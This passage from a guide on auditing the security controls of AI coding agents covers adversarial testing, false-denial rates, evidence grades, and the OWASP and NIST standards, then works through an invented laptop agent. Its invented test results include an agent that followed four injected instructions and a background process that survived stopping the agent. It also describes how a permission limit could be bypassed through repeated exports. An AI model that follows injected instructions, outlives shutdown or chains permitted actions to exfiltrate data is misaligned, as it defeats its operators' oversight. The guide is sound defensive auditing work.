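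For this reason, the auditor should also engage a tester who knows how the controls work and adapts each attempt to the last refusal. The report should state how long the tester tried and what they knew, because a percentage would mean little. OWASP likewise advises basing confidence on adversarial testing and independent analysis rather than on whether "all tests pass". It also warns against letting an agent write both security-critical code and the tests for it. By the same reasoning, the audited agent should not write its own audit.

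### Measures besides attacks stopped

A control that refuses everything stops every attack. The verdict therefore needs four further measures, taken during ordinary work.

The false denial rate is the share of legitimate actions that the control refuses. Small rates add up over a long task. At the 0.4% that Anthropic reported for its classifier, a task with 150 checked actions has a 45% chance of at least one false denial.

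User burden is the number of prompts and workarounds per task. OpenAI's guide warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. If developers are running a second, unapproved agent, the official agent's clean record is very weak evidence that the controls work. An auditor can ask developers about this and check their machines for other agent programs.

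The auditor should record both the typical delay and the slowest 5% of delays. An approval service that usually takes half a second but sometimes takes two minutes will tempt users to switch it off.

To judge the log, the auditor can pick 20 actions, some allowed and some blocked, and ask a colleague who was not present to reconstruct them from the log alone. According to OpenAI, the record should at least show:

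- who started the task, which agent acted and what the task was
- the policy and context that applied, with sensitive content removed
- the tool's action and its destination
- approvals and refusals
- the result and any lasting effect

The colleague should be able to tell a blocked attempt from a completed one. The log can also leak secrets, so the auditor should search it for the dummy keys.

### Three grades of evidence

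| Grade | Example | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor statement | The documentation says that commands cannot read the home directory | Whether this version does what the documentation describes |
| Configuration seen | The auditor finds the rule in the settings file | Whether the program enforces the rule |
| Behaviour tested | The auditor tries to read a file there and fails | Other routes, later versions and other machines |

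The Claude Code fault, in which one invalid entry disabled the rest of the managed settings, shows the difference between the last two grades. An auditor reading the settings file would have found the correct rules, but only a test would have shown that they had no effect.

For some facts, such as what the vendor's server does with the data it receives, the only evidence is usually the vendor's own statement. The auditor should write the evidence grade beside each control and count a dangerous chain as broken only if somebody has tested the control that breaks it.

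### What OWASP and NIST ask of an auditor

OWASP (2025) published a list of risks for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* highlights the list's principle of "least agency", which extends least privilege to autonomy, so that an agent should have only as much autonomy as its bounded task requires. SC Media reports that the mitigations include allowlists, sandboxes and kill switches that can revoke a compromised tool across all deployments.

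OWASP (2026) has since revised its more general Top 10 for LLM Applications, checking expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in the announcement, says that excessive agency now ranks third and that expert judgement and the incident data match most clearly on this risk. According to the announcement, OWASP has also received the Agent Control Standard, which deals with enforcing limits while an agent runs.

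OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard* (AISVS) is much more useful for testing. It contains 191 requirements, each intended to be testable, at three levels of assurance. OWASP recommends at least the second level for most production systems. A companion wiki lists audit steps and the evidence to collect. Beard notes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the chapter on agents covers spending limits, human approval for high-impact actions, tool isolation and kill switches.

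NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems through overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance tailored from a baseline. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists separate overlays for single agents and groups of agents, but only as proposed use cases. Its title reflects a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

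| Document | Status and date | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Released December 2025 | Risks to look for |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 edition, announced 2 September 2026 | Risks ranked partly by incident data |
| OWASP Agent Control Standard | Donation announced 2 September 2026 | Guidance on enforcement at run time |
| OWASP AISVS | Version 1.0, stable; the project page gives no release date | Requirements to test, with suggested evidence |
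| NIST overlays for agents | Proposed, as of 20 October 2026; the only outline available is for predictive AI | Nothing specific to agents to test against yet |

Even a testable requirement can be too weak. One AISVS requirement is to "verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule", which a key that changes once a year would satisfy. An auditor should add a maximum credential lifetime and the timed revocation test.

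Auditors who use AISVS also have to reach the verdict themselves. OWASP states that the standard does not define a method for assessing risk, so an auditor who finds 180 requirements met and 11 unmet still has to decide whether the 11 matter. OWASP is developing AIVSS, a separate scoring system for agent risks. Version 0.8 includes a factor for mitigations and a caveat about ordinal scales, on which a risk that scores 8 is worse than one that scores 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. A score therefore can't replace a description of what could happen.

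The auditor also needs to test combinations of permissions, as OpenAI's guide calls for, and can use the closure calculation to choose which ones to try first. Surapani and colleagues identify a related gap, the lack of limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions. An agent that may export ten customer records at a time could export the whole database through repeated requests, so the auditor should test cumulative exports as well as single requests. None of the twelve AISVS chapters is devoted to undisclosed functions. To check for them, the auditor needs the version comparisons and outside monitoring described earlier.

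### The laptop agent after the changes

The original calculation for the invented laptop agent ended with six serious harms, three open to outsiders and three to the update controller. Suppose the developer's company makes three changes:

- **Confinement.** The whole agent program runs in a virtual machine that contains one project and none of the developer's personal files. It can contact only the model provider, a read-only copy of the software package registry, a few documentation sites and a credential broker.
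- **Credential broker.** The company revokes the one-year token. The broker, which runs outside the virtual machine, uses short-lived credentials to read one repository and propose changes to it. It refuses to merge or delete anything. It also adds the key for the model, so the virtual machine holds no real credentials.
- **Controlled updates.** Automatic updates are off, and the virtual machine starts only versions that the company has reviewed.

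| Harm | What outsiders can still do | What the update controller can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain private files | Take the project's code, if a listed host accepts uploads | Take the project's code, which the program already sends to the model |
| Run commands as the developer | Run commands inside the virtual machine only | The same, through a reviewed version or settings from the vendor's server |
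| Change the company's code | Propose a change, which a colleague must approve | The same |

None of the six harms remains in its original form. OpenAI's guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone else has to make a decision. Before the changes, this included publishing the developer's private keys and altering the company's code. Now it is limited to damaging a copy of the project or leaking its source code.

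The calculation must also include what the developer does with the agent's work. If she runs the project on her laptop under her own account, outside the virtual machine, she runs whatever the agent wrote. This requires another rule, "outsiders can alter the project + the developer runs it outside the virtual machine = outsiders can run commands as the developer". Her laptop still has her mail, keys and logged-in tools, so the other two harms return too. The update controller can again cause all three harms in the same way. Opening the project in an editor that runs project files automatically could have the same effect.

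The auditor then tests the new arrangement, with these invented results:

| Test | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 240 different forbidden reads, writes and connections | All failed | Behaviour tested |
| Merging, deleting and reaching other repositories through the broker | All refused | Behaviour tested |
| Revocation just after a new token | Last request accepted four seconds later | Behaviour tested |
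| Stopping the agent | A background program survived, but ended when the virtual machine shut down | Behaviour tested |
| Starting an unreviewed version | Refused | Behaviour tested |
| 100 tasks containing injected instructions | The agent followed four, and none crossed the boundary | Behaviour tested |
| Settings sent by the vendor's server | The vendor says they cannot widen permissions | Vendor statement |
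| Two weeks of ordinary work | 9 of 1,200 legitimate actions refused (0.75%), about three prompts a day | Behaviour tested |

The injection test is weaker evidence for the boundary than it seems, because only four of the 100 tasks tested the boundary at all. Four clean trials alone would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. The evidence that the boundary holds comes mainly from the 240 direct attempts to cross it.

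### Writing the verdict

An auditor can accept an agent if every remaining harm is tolerable and somebody has tested each control that prevents a worse one. If the remaining harms are tolerable only while named people keep doing specific things, the auditor can accept the agent with conditions. The auditor should reject the agent if a chain of actions could still lead to serious harm, or if only a vendor's statement suggests that it couldn't.

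The original laptop agent is a clear rejection. For the confined version, the auditor might write:

The verdict is **accept with conditions**, for version 4.2 in the tested virtual machine, for six months or until a change requires a new review. A stranger or the vendor could still damage this copy of the project, leak its source code or propose a harmful change, and the head of engineering accepts this risk. The developer must open and run the project only inside the virtual machine until a colleague has reviewed the agent's changes, and the code host must require that colleague's approval before any merge. The security team must record the vendor's settings daily, and if they change, the agent must stop until someone has reviewed them. Whoever stops the agent in an emergency must also shut down the virtual machine and revoke access at the broker.

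The code host enforces the second condition, but the first depends on the developer remembering to follow it. The company can make a lapse less likely by keeping unreviewed work only in the virtual machine, with no shared folder that would let her open it on the laptop. If the company can neither do this nor rely on her to follow the rule, the auditor should reject the agent, because opening unreviewed work on the laptop would make all six harms possible again.
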